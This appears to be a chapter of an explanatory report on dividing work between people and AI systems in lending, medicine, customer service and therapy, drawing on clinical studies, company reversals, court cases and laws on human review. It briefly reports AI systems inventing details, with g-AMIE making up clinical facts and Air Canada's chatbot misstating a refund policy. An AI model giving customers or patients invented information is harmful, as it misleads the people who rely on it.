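Reviewing one of g-AMIE's cases took a doctor about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. At that rate, a doctor who could complete three text consultations an hour could review five cases instead. But the time for full consultations comes from an earlier study, and doctors may be faster when they speak to patients than when they type. The reviewers spent slightly more time on g-AMIE's notes than on the clinicians' notes, probably because g-AMIE's were longer.

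The reviewers edited often, and thought that about 40% of the sections they read, across all three groups, needed a clinically important change. With g-AMIE, they most often saw a reason to change the plan, and many of their other edits only shortened the text. They also consistently corrected details the system had made up.

But independent doctors thought that the edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in about four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. They also judged that the reviewer had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 43% of cases. Edits to the clinicians' notes tended to improve the diagnosis, perhaps because those notes started out worse.

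Approval still helped in some ways. The researchers found that edits improved recommendations for follow-up, and that reviewers sometimes added safety advice that a rating of the diagnosis would miss. The reviewers and the independent doctors may also have disagreed about what a good note should contain. Still, the result fits the evidence that people often worsen the answers of a model that outperforms them, and it weakens the case for asking a doctor to rewrite everything. The doctor might do more good by checking for a few specific dangers, such as a patient who needs hospital care.

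In the study, one of g-AMIE's notes did not mention that the patient might need to be admitted to hospital. The system also asked about only 64% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each case. This was still more than either group of clinicians asked about, and no clinician would be expected to ask about all of them. In interviews, reviewers said they wanted more ways to escalate a case and to contact the patient directly.

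The delay is another weakness, because a patient with a dangerous symptom gets no individual advice while her case waits for a doctor. The arrangement therefore needs a rule that moves urgent cases out of the queue.

#### In a real clinic

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a later version of the system on 100 real patients at a clinic in Boston. The patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Their clinicians were supposed to receive the transcript and a summary beforehand.

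The study dropped g-AMIE's most important restriction by letting the system tell patients about possible diagnoses at the end of the chat, before their own clinician had considered the case. For safety, a doctor watched every conversation live on a shared screen. She could stop the chat if she saw a risk of harm or serious distress, or if the patient asked to stop, and she spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any errors.

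The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation. They made remarks to three patients, in one case because the system had said that a past operation was in the future. A run of 100 conversations without a stop is reassuring, but it leaves room for a small risk. The highest rate $p$ that would still produce no stops in $n$ conversations 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

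With 100 conversations, $p$ is about 3%. The clinic had also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and people whose main complaint was about mental health. Two patients had to leave the study during the chat because they wanted to discuss one of the excluded subjects instead of the complaint on their record. The lender's customer who asked about a payment date was a similar case.

The system's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was correct in 56%. Independent doctors found no significant difference in safety between the system's plans and the clinicians', but they thought the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine patients and read their records as well as the chat.

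The handover to the clinician was less reliable. In 16 of 60 surveys, the clinician said they had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. The researchers had to move transcripts to the clinic's systems and email them, so a better connection to those systems might solve this. Clinicians found the material helpful in 75% of the other 44 surveys. Several said it let them spend the appointment checking information instead of collecting it.

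Live supervision also removed any saving in doctors' time, because one doctor watched the chat and another clinician still saw the patient, so it suits a first test better than everyday use. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a larger trial with Included Health, an American virtual care provider, and Google has since said the trial is under way.

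### The model acts within limits and people check a share

In the fourth arrangement, the model completes ordinary cases without waiting for anyone. People set its limits, handle the cases that fall outside them, and check some of the cases the model completes.

Utah began a pilot of this kind in January 2026, using an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions. The system looks at the patient's existing prescriptions and asks the questions a doctor would ask before a renewal. It then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor, and it cannot start a new treatment. At launch the pilot covered about 190 common drugs and excluded pain medication, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injections. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could renew drugs in that class on its own.

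Renewal is a sensible place to try this arrangement because the doctor who first prescribed the drug has already made the hardest decision. Patients can also come to harm if they run out of tablets because nobody was available to renew the prescription. The American Medical Association, the largest association of American doctors, objected that AI poses serious risks to patients if doctors are not involved.

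The initial review gives limited protection against rare errors. If doctors found nothing wrong in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 120 errors in 10,000 renewals, by the same calculation as for the Boston clinic. The first 250 patients may also include very few who take an unusual combination of drugs. A renewal is routine only if nothing important has changed, so an unsafe renewal can look routine if the patient doesn't mention a new medicine or a pregnancy.

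#### Companies that brought people back

Two companies quickly adopted this arrangement in customer service, then partly reversed it. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, which it said was equal to the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

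Klarna kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 people. The company had changed its mind about whether customers should be able to reach a person, but it continued to automate more of the work.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and answering phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were still needed and let the workers stay.

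Even the bank's own figure gave weak support for the cuts. A reduction of 2,000 calls a week is about 44 for each of the 45 workers, or nine a day. Full-time phone staff would handle many more than that unless the calls were very long. The remaining calls may also have been harder, as happens at the lender when the model takes all the simple requests.

These reversals are weaker evidence than the trials, because neither company compared similar customers with and without the new system. But they show how a firm can misjudge an arrangement when it counts the conversations AI handles and ignores the work AI doesn't handle.

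### Which function the person kept

| Arrangement | What the person kept | What took effect without a person judging the case |
|---|---|---|
| The person talks and the model suggests | The conversation and the decision | Nothing |
| The model interviews and a person decides | The decision | The choice of questions |
| The model drafts and a clinician approves | Permission to send the advice | The choice of questions |
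| The model acts within limits | The limits, the exceptions and a share of the checking | Most ordinary cases |

Control over the final step is a poor measure of how much a person contributes. The doctors in Madrid kept every function, yet they followed many wrong suggestions. The recruiters in the Philippines left the interview to the AI and made more successful hires, perhaps because they and the AI did different jobs. The doctors who reviewed g-AMIE's notes had to repeat its reasoning, and their edits to its diagnoses did more harm than good. These results fit Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people and AI do better together when they handle different parts of a task, although the studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

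The lender can use different arrangements for different tasks. The last suits changes of payment date, and the second suits finding out a customer's circumstances. When a customer seems distressed, the worker should do the talking while the model suggests questions she may have missed.

The recruitment experiment is the best starting point for a refusal, because the worker would form her own judgement from the customer's answers instead of correcting a draft. But she should also be able to question the customer herself. A recruiter who rejects a suitable applicant can usually hire someone else, but the lender's customer can't easily replace a payment plan she needed.

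The arrangements also save very different amounts of time. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, workers resolved 14% more issues per hour, so they spent about 12% less time on each. Reviewing g-AMIE's drafts took 40% less time than a text consultation. When a model acts alone and nobody checks the case, it saves nearly all the time a person would have spent on it. A lender that compares only labour costs will therefore want the model to perform as many functions as possible alone, including refusals.

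## Functions reserved for people whatever the model's skill

The expected-cost rule cannot reserve refusals for people permanently, so any reason for doing so must hold even if a model handles them better than people do. Defenders of such limits have offered four reasons: someone must be answerable for the decision; the person affected is owed a hearing by someone who can make an exception; the decision commits the firm or is irreversible; and the relationship with a person is itself the service.

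Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, that computers should not replace people in some functions, and that this "has nothing to do with what computers can or cannot be made to do" (quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine*, 2025). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by turning the user's statements into questions. He was startled by how quickly people confided in it, and more worried when psychiatrists suggested using such programs with patients.

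Weizenbaum granted that a computer might make correct judicial or psychiatric decisions. He still objected to letting it make them because it would reach them on "bases no human being should be willing to accept", according to *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on his work.

Weizenbaum gave less help in deciding which functions the claim covers. According to Downes, who writes about education and technology, Weizenbaum would reject projects that ought to disgust any civilised person and projects with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee. His example of the second kind was automatic speech recognition, which many people now use to dictate messages and some disabled people need to use a computer. He admitted that his judgements had no moral force for anyone but himself, so a lender needs reasons that would persuade someone who does not share his disgust.

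### Someone has to answer for the decision

Weizenbaum warned in 1972 that when a machine gives the answer, no human is responsible for it and nobody has a basis for challenging it. Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility in this way in the 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. A page the chatbot linked to said the airline did not give this reduction after travel. Moffatt flew and made his claim, and the airline refused it.

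Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

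The ruling does not bind other courts, and the tribunal awarded damages for misleading information instead of enforcing the chatbot's answer as a contract. But the ruling shows that a firm can be answerable for a statement that no employee approved. If the invented lender's model tells a customer that her payments will fall to £60 and she relies on this, the lender may have to compensate her for her loss. The need for someone to be answerable therefore does not by itself justify requiring a person in every case.

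Adding a person can even make it harder to hold the right people to account. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over the system. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

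One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, but the aircraft's design had added to it. At one point the nose was so high that the computer treated the sensor reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

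Elish found the same pattern after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the woman, and the car's own automatic braking did not work while Uber's system was driving. Yet within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

If a lender puts a worker's name on a model's loan refusals but gives her no time to read them, she could take the blame for errors she had no chance to catch. Cigna's doctors were in a similar position when they signed denials in batches, though they had more power to object than a junior clerk has.

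*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether overseers feel responsible when software narrows their choices. Its 274 participants watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each, the drone ran into trouble and six actions appeared on the screen. Participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI system had greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one. In the last video every action led to a crash, so everyone had a failure to judge.

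Participants with one option felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause it and understood it less well, but they did not hold the system's developer more responsible. They were more accurate than the other groups because the AI left them only the right action in the first nine videos. Reducing the options from six to two did not detectably improve accuracy.

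The participants were not trained overseers, and nothing real was at stake. Feeling responsible is also different from being able to prevent harm. Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, so a firm could make its workers feel responsible by adding a second option that they would never have good reason to choose. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. Their participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

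The need for someone to be answerable therefore justifies a narrower rule than requiring a person to sign off on every case. The manager who can change a function's model, policy and staffing should answer for its results. A worker should answer for a particular refusal only if she could have discovered that it was wrong and stopped it.

### A hearing from someone who can make an exception

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, failed an automated background check when she applied for federal housing assistance. The check had flagged her by mistake, and the error was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into it. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) takes the case from a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and concludes that it does not justify a general right to have a person decide.

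Huq first considers the intrinsic value of taking part in a decision. A machine may spare a person the humiliation of having a rushed official judge her failings in public or simply dislike her, though people often assume that a human decision respects them more. Huq cites users who found a therapy chatbot easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. The lender's customer might also prefer to tell a model about her credit card.

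Huq then considers facts that only the applicant knows. These matter if they could change the result, but many rules allow only certain facts to count. If a benefit depends only on income and household size, an official cannot lawfully use anything else the applicant tells them. Some applicants hope for mercy, but Huq points out that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it.

Huq was writing about systems that classify people from a fixed set of data. With a language model, a customer can bring up an unexpected fact and get follow-up questions about it. This strengthens his argument in one respect, because she no longer needs a person just to have her explanation taken in, though she may still need someone who can make an exception to the policy.

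Suppose the lender refuses a reduced plan to anyone who broke an earlier plan within the past year. A customer broke hers because she spent six weeks in hospital. The model can record this and may identify it as a good reason. If the lender lets the model excuse hospital stays, the lender has written another rule, and the next customer will have a reason that nobody anticipated. If the lender lets the model grant any exception that seems fair, the model is setting the lender's policy case by case.

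An error rate is of little use here, because counting errors requires a standard for the right answer, and a customer who asks for an exception is questioning whether the standard should apply to her. Two experienced managers might disagree about the hospital stay without either making a mistake. The lender needs someone who has authority over the policy and can defend the decision to this customer and to the next one who is refused.

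Huq acknowledges part of this, saying that human decisions can keep legal rules open to revision, though he thinks institutions can arrange this elsewhere. He also considers machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, likewise argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations for which algorithms are unsuited. These claims about what machines cannot do may not remain true, but the argument about who has authority over the policy would apply even to a model that reasoned very well about fairness.

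### Commitments and irreversible decisions

After *Moffatt*, a firm cannot assume that a disclaimer or a link will protect it, so it has good reason to control the commitments its model can make. It can often do so with limits. The lender could let its model waive charges up to £50 and have software block anything larger. A bad waiver would then cost at most £50, and having a person review it would add little.

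Irreversible decisions seem to need more care. For example, the lender may be unable to take back a debt once it has sold it to a collection agency. But if the model makes fewer mistakes than the workers, giving the decision to a worker produces more irreversible mistakes. Sometimes a delay is enough to protect the customer. The lender could notify her 30 days before any sale and cancel it if she objects. But waiting can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient's prescription runs out.

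Whether a decision can be reversed matters mainly because it determines when the customer must be heard. If the lender wrongly refuses to move a payment date, the customer can complain and the lender can correct it next week. If the lender sells her debt, a complaint may come too late to help, so a person who can make an exception should consider her case before the sale.

### When the relationship is the service

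Some services seem pointless unless a person provides them. Weizenbaum put psychiatry in this group, along with any function that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". A survey by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School suggests that many Americans would also reserve some jobs for people, though perhaps fewer than he would have.

Friis and Riley surveyed 2,357 adults on 940 occupations. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, participants rated each occupation twice, first for the AI of the day and then for an imagined AI that did the job better than people at lower cost. They supported automating 30% of occupations in the first case and 58% in the second. They resisted automating the other 42% even then, but Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% Of Jobs, According to New Study* (2026)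 reports strong moral objections to only about 12%, or roughly 110 occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists.

The Poznań University of Economics and Business paper *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* reports that 94–96% of respondents supported using AI as a tool for human workers. This fits the idea of reserving some functions for people.

The survey is a rough guide to any particular job. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the researchers' abstract, reports 23,570 ratings, about 25 per occupation. Participants also judged whole occupations, so the results do not show whether they would mind a model scheduling a therapist's appointments. A debt adviser's work is mostly arithmetic and rules, but it becomes more like a therapist's when a customer breaks down.

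A majority's preference doesn't settle what an individual should get. Front Porch Republic mentions a 2022 study in which 55% of the sample preferred therapy from an AI, and most of the job applicants in the Philippine hiring experiment chose the AI interviewer. If the relationship is the service, a client who wants a person should be able to have one, and she should know which she is talking to. It is harder to justify denying her a program because other people find the idea repugnant. Some caution is still warranted, because people became attached to the early chatbot ELIZA very quickly while misunderstanding what it was, and someone in crisis may not be making a considered choice.

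### The case against requiring a person

A reserved function requires staff, and the people it is meant to protect have to wait for a staff member. A customer who writes to the lender at nine in the evening gets neither a refusal nor an exception that night. The lender also has to pay the staff, and if it recovers the cost from borrowers, customers who never needed an exception pay for those who did.

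Requiring a person to decide can also make decisions worse. Huq cites several studies in which probation officers who overrode a statistical risk assessment made the predictions less accurate. In 2005 the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from a simple scoring system for sentences. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found larger racial disparities. After residents objected, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a model that was good at finding dangerous water pipes, and the people who replaced it found far fewer. The meta-analyses of people working with AI also suggest that human involvement can make decisions worse.

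The most serious objection to these rules concerns people who have no access to a professional. Microsoft's diagnostic system beat general physicians on difficult simulated cases, and a patient with no doctor gains nothing from a rule that only a doctor may diagnose her. Pluribus News' *Can a chatbot be your therapist?* reports that advocates make the same argument about therapy, saying chatbots can fill gaps left by a shortage of therapists. Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that a ban may deny residents a safe and effective treatment. Bans may also fail to stop people from using chatbots. The head of one mental health app told Newsday that millions of people use such tools and are "not going back".

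A hypothetical clinic shows how far this objection applies. Its therapists can treat 500 of the 800 people who ask for help, and 60% of those they treat improve as a result.

| What the clinic does | People helped by therapists | People helped by a program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses therapists only | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Adds a program that helps 30% of the other 300 people | 300 | 90 | 390 |
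| Dismisses half the therapists and gives everyone else the program | 150 | 165 | 315 |

A law banning the program would deny 90 people help. But a clinic that buys the program and halves its staff can still say it helps more people than before, even though it helps 75 fewer than if it had kept all its therapists. The shortage supports adding the program, but it is a poor reason to cut staff. These figures assume that the program harms nobody, which is least certain for people in crisis.

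Given these objections, the relationship justifies a right to choose a person, and the firm's commitments justify limits on what a model may promise, but neither justifies barring the model from ordinary cases. The case for a hearing is stronger. Researchers count errors against a standard, so evidence that people make more errors does not show who should decide on exceptions to that standard. The objection that some people would get nobody is also weak for refusals, because a firm that can turn a customer down is already dealing with her and can pay someone to consider her case. A hearing does cause delay, but the lender can pause charges while she waits.

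### Why refusing differs from approving

If the reason for involving a person is to give the customer a hearing, most approvals do not need a person, because the customer got what she asked for and can still turn it down. A customer who is refused, however, has to persuade the lender to change its mind.

The lender can also detect wrong approvals more easily than wrong refusals. If it approves a plan that a customer cannot afford, her missed payments appear in its accounts. If it wrongly refuses her, she may borrow elsewhere or stop writing, and the lender never learns whether she would have kept up the payments. The hiring experiment had the same gap. A lender should therefore trust a low measured error rate less for refusals than for approvals.

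Huq also rejects the proposal that a person should review only decisions that go against someone. Undeserving applicants will ask for review along with deserving ones, and the reviewer cannot always tell them apart. People with money and education may also be more likely to appeal. Supporters tend to overlook the harm done by reversing a correct decision. For example, a benefit may go to someone who does not qualify while a person in need goes without.

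The lender can address the concern about who appeals by having a worker review every proposed refusal before it takes effect, so that no customer has to ask. The other objection remains. Suppose the model proposes to refuse 100 customers and is wrong about five. Reviewers reverse four of those five refusals, but they also grant plans to nine of the 95 customers whom the policy rightly excluded. Wrongful refusals fall from five to one, but total mistakes rise from five to ten. A lender that reserves refusals for people should admit that it may be accepting more lenient mistakes to avoid harsh ones. That is easier to defend for a repayment plan, where the lender bears most of the cost of leniency, than for bail, where a stranger may suffer a violent crime.

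Approving a request can also harm the customer. A new loan to pay off her arrears may hurt her more than a refusal, and so may a plan at £150 a month when she has £60 to spare. The lender should let its model approve requests alone only where software has checked that the customer can afford the result.

### Laws on AI therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025), which took effect on 1 August 2025, was one of the first laws to reserve a whole service for people. Only a licensed professional may provide or advertise therapy to the public in Illinois. A therapist may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary work such as keeping records, but remains responsible for the results. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first consent in writing.

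In Illinois, a therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it, so the treatment plan is a reserved function. For therapeutic conversation and emotion detection, Illinois rules out even assistance from AI. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, according to Bill Sponsor (2025), a website that tracks legislation. A similar ban on detecting emotions in debt collection would stop a lender's model from alerting a worker to a distressed customer, which could leave more distress unnoticed.

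The Illinois General Assembly says the act should protect people from unqualified providers while respecting access to faith-based and community support, and the act exempts religious counselling. Illinois drew this line according to its power to license rather than moral repugnance, since Friis and Riley's respondents put clergy among the jobs most closed to AI. Becker's Behavioral Health (*5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026) notes that most state bans on AI therapy chatbots rest on the states' authority to license mental health professionals.

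Nevada also restricted AI therapy in 2025. Quartz (2026) reports that providers there may use AI for paperwork if they check the output, and that fines reach $15,000. Utah allows therapy chatbots but regulates them, partly by requiring disclosure that they are AI. Five more states passed restrictions in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health, including a Colorado law in effect since 12 August.

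Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* (2026) explains that Maine requires a licensed professional to deliver therapy, whereas Nebraska requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and forbids services from presenting them as professional mental health care. Nebraska's law leaves adults free to confide in a chatbot and mainly protects them from mistaking it for a person or for professional care. This fits the argument from the relationship better than a ban does, but it offers little protection to someone too distressed to take in the disclosure.

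### Insurance denials in California

Since 1 January 2025, California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make those decisions. Insurers can still let software approve a request with no clinician involved.

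The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who signs a batch of denials without opening a file has not done this. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, so an investigator would need records of what the doctor opened. California also limits how long patients wait, generally to five business days for a request made before treatment and 72 hours for an urgent one. These deadlines partly address the objection about delay, but they also put pressure on an insurer with too few reviewers.

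Other states use weaker wording than California. Aesop Academy (2026) reports that Indiana, Utah and Washington have barred health insurers from using AI as the sole basis for denying or modifying claims. Under that wording, an insurer might argue that a brief look by a person counts as a second basis. That argument is harder to make in California, because its law lists what the clinician must consider.

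### Automated decisions under European law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

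Huq read the article in 2020 as a right to opt out. In its December 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice treated it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA for information about the score, it replied that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions.

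The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. If only the bank's choice counted as a decision, neither company would have to give the woman an explanation, since SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling concerned two companies, but its reasoning may also apply within one. If the lender's workers refuse a plan almost every time the model gives a low affordability score, a regulator could conclude that producing the score is itself the decision.

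Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 say that human oversight under Article 22 must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* therefore goes too far in saying that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of this review. But the guidelines are vague about time and do not say how often to expect a real reviewer to disagree.

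In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to make clear that a firm can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Britain has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A British lender may automate most significant decisions if it informs the customer and lets her comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information, which a customer in arrears may well mention. Under the act, a decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so a token approval does not take it outside the rules.

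Critics dispute whether such rights achieve anything. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, considers aims from accuracy to dignity and concludes that Article 22 has failed on all of them. He wants the law to support people's agency in ways other than a human in the loop. Huq proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his position as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. A well-tested model would help most applicants more than a careless reviewer would, but a customer with a reason nobody foresaw would have no one who could change the policy for her.

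### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

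The EU AI Act does not generally require a person to judge each case. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Systems that assess creditworthiness are high-risk, but a system that only arranges repayment plans for existing borrowers may not be. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring, to December 2027 at the latest, so lenders need to check which date is in force.

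### How the laws identify a rubber stamp

| Law | What a person must do | What real involvement requires | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy act | Conduct therapy and approve treatment plans | A licensed professional reviews the plan and is responsible for it | How thorough the review must be |
| California SB 1120 | Deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds | A competent clinician considers the recommendation, the history and the circumstances | How long the review must take |
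| GDPR Article 22 | Take part in significant decisions, unless an exception applies | A reviewer with authority and competence considers all the relevant data | How much reliance on a score is too much |
| AI Act Article 14 | Oversee the system, though usually not each case | The overseer can understand, override and stop it | Whether the overseer ever does so |

Most of these tests describe what the reviewer has or must look at. A plan in Nevada shows how an arrangement could meet many of them and still push the reviewer towards agreement. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes the state's plan to have AI draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and other evidence, with at least one human referee reviewing each draft. Officials hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, which would help people waiting for money.

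The referee would have the evidence, the legal knowledge and the authority to change the ruling. But she could accept the draft just by signing it, while if she disagreed she would have to revise it and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. Five minutes is also too short to read the transcript of a long hearing. A court that looked only at her qualifications and powers might accept this as a human decision. It would learn more from how long she spent on each file, how often she changed a draft and whether her changes were right.

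## Checking a division of work before and after launch

The lender should record who performs each function and why. If a worker recommends plans because people still do this better, the lender has reason to review that assignment when a better model becomes available, but a worker should still decide refusals if the lender assigned them to a worker because it owes customers a hearing.

A workable procedure has seven steps: list the functions, mark those that people must perform for reasons other than skill, analyse interdependence for the rest, choose an arrangement for each, count the reviewers' hours, test the workers and the model together, and monitor the results.

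### A draft division

The hypothetical lender has already listed its eight functions, but two are too broad to assign as single tasks. It needs to assign approving a plan separately from refusing one, and recording a complaint separately from ruling on it.

The lender has workers handle refusals so that a customer can ask for an exception. Workers also rule on complaints, because the customer is often objecting to something the model did. They make recommendations too, but the lender marks that restriction as temporary because it depends on the model's skill.

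The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the British data protection regulator, covers customers who ask a person to review an automated decision. As under the European guidelines, the reviewer needs the relevant data and real authority, and should also consider any new evidence from the customer. The lender can give its workers the same data, authority and evidence before a refusal takes effect. The guidance adds that spot checks do not satisfy the right to a review, because the customer must be able to start it herself. Auditing a sample of the plans the model approved therefore does not replace a way for customers to object.

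The interdependence analysis mostly adds conditions to the remaining functions. The model can compare a customer's answers with the lender's records, but a genuine borrower who has moved house may fail the check, so a worker needs another way to reach her. The model can enter a new payment date if software then checks the record and the customer knows to change her own standing order.

The lender then chooses an arrangement for each function. The model handles identity checks, explanations, account changes and affordable plans within limits. For recommendations and refusals, the model interviews the customer and a worker decides. Distressed customers talk to a worker.

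### Counting the hours

This draft might leave the workers with the following on an ordinary day.

| Work | Cases | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that a worker must recommend or decide | 20 | 25 | 500 |
| Distressed customers | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| Complaints | 4 | 60 | 240 |
| Audits of plans the model approved | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| Ordinary requests handled without the model, for practice | 8 | 5 | 40 |

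The total is 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours. If each worker has five hours a day for cases, the lender needs four workers. With three, it is five hours short. A manager would probably cut the audits and the practice first, because no customer is waiting for them. But this would save less than three hours and remove two of the lender's ways of detecting problems. Hiring a fourth worker or offering later appointments would be safer.

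### Checking the division as a whole

A division of work can fail even when each assignment looks sensible. In 2014, Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, engineers at Georgia Tech, published five requirements for any division of work between people and machines.

| Requirement | A failure it would catch at the lender |
|---|---|
| Each party can perform every function it has | A worker decides refusals but cannot grant exceptions |
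| Each party can perform all its functions together | Two distressed customers write while the only worker on duty is making a promised call |
| The division needs only a reasonable amount of coordination | Workers spend more time reading handoffs than helping customers |
| The division suits the way the work changes over time | Requests pile up just before payments fall due on the 1st |
| The designers chose the division deliberately and early | The lender buys software, then gives workers whatever it cannot do |

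Feigh and Pritchett did not claim that these requirements identify the best division. They also warned that many problems depend on timing and so appear only in a simulation or in live work.

Both had contributed to an earlier NASA project that turned such concerns into measurements. Eric Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, the project's final report, proposes eight measures: workload, the coherence of each party's role, mismatches between responsibility and authority, interruptions, how often conditions go beyond what the automation can handle, whether people can adapt their way of working, how predictable their work is, and how well the whole team performs.

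Mismatches, where one party performs a function and another answers for the outcome, are easy to count. Each one obliges the responsible party to monitor the other. If the lender holds workers responsible for every account change the model makes, they must also monitor those changes, which is work not included in the lender's table of hours. One way to measure coherence is to calculate the share of functions that belong entirely to one party.

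The project tried the measurements on four simulated ways of dividing a landing approach between a pilot and the automation. The most automated division scored only 67% for coherence, the same as a mixed one, because it left the pilot with scattered leftover tasks. Two of the divisions caused about five times as many interruptions as the other two. The divisions that let the pilot manage the flight path directly did better when the aircraft had to descend quickly, but automation did better when the path needed constant adjustment. No people took part, and the simulated pilot always remembered to resume an interrupted task, which a worker at the lender may not do.

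### What the worker's screen should show

The remaining design question is how the worker gets the information she needs under the division of work. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen rules of thumb for displays, grouped by what a team has to do together.

| Purpose | Heuristic | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
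| Noticing events | Make signals easy to spot and tell apart | A distress alert looks and sounds unlike a routine message |
| | Arrange data so that patterns emerge | A chart of six months' payments makes a decline obvious |
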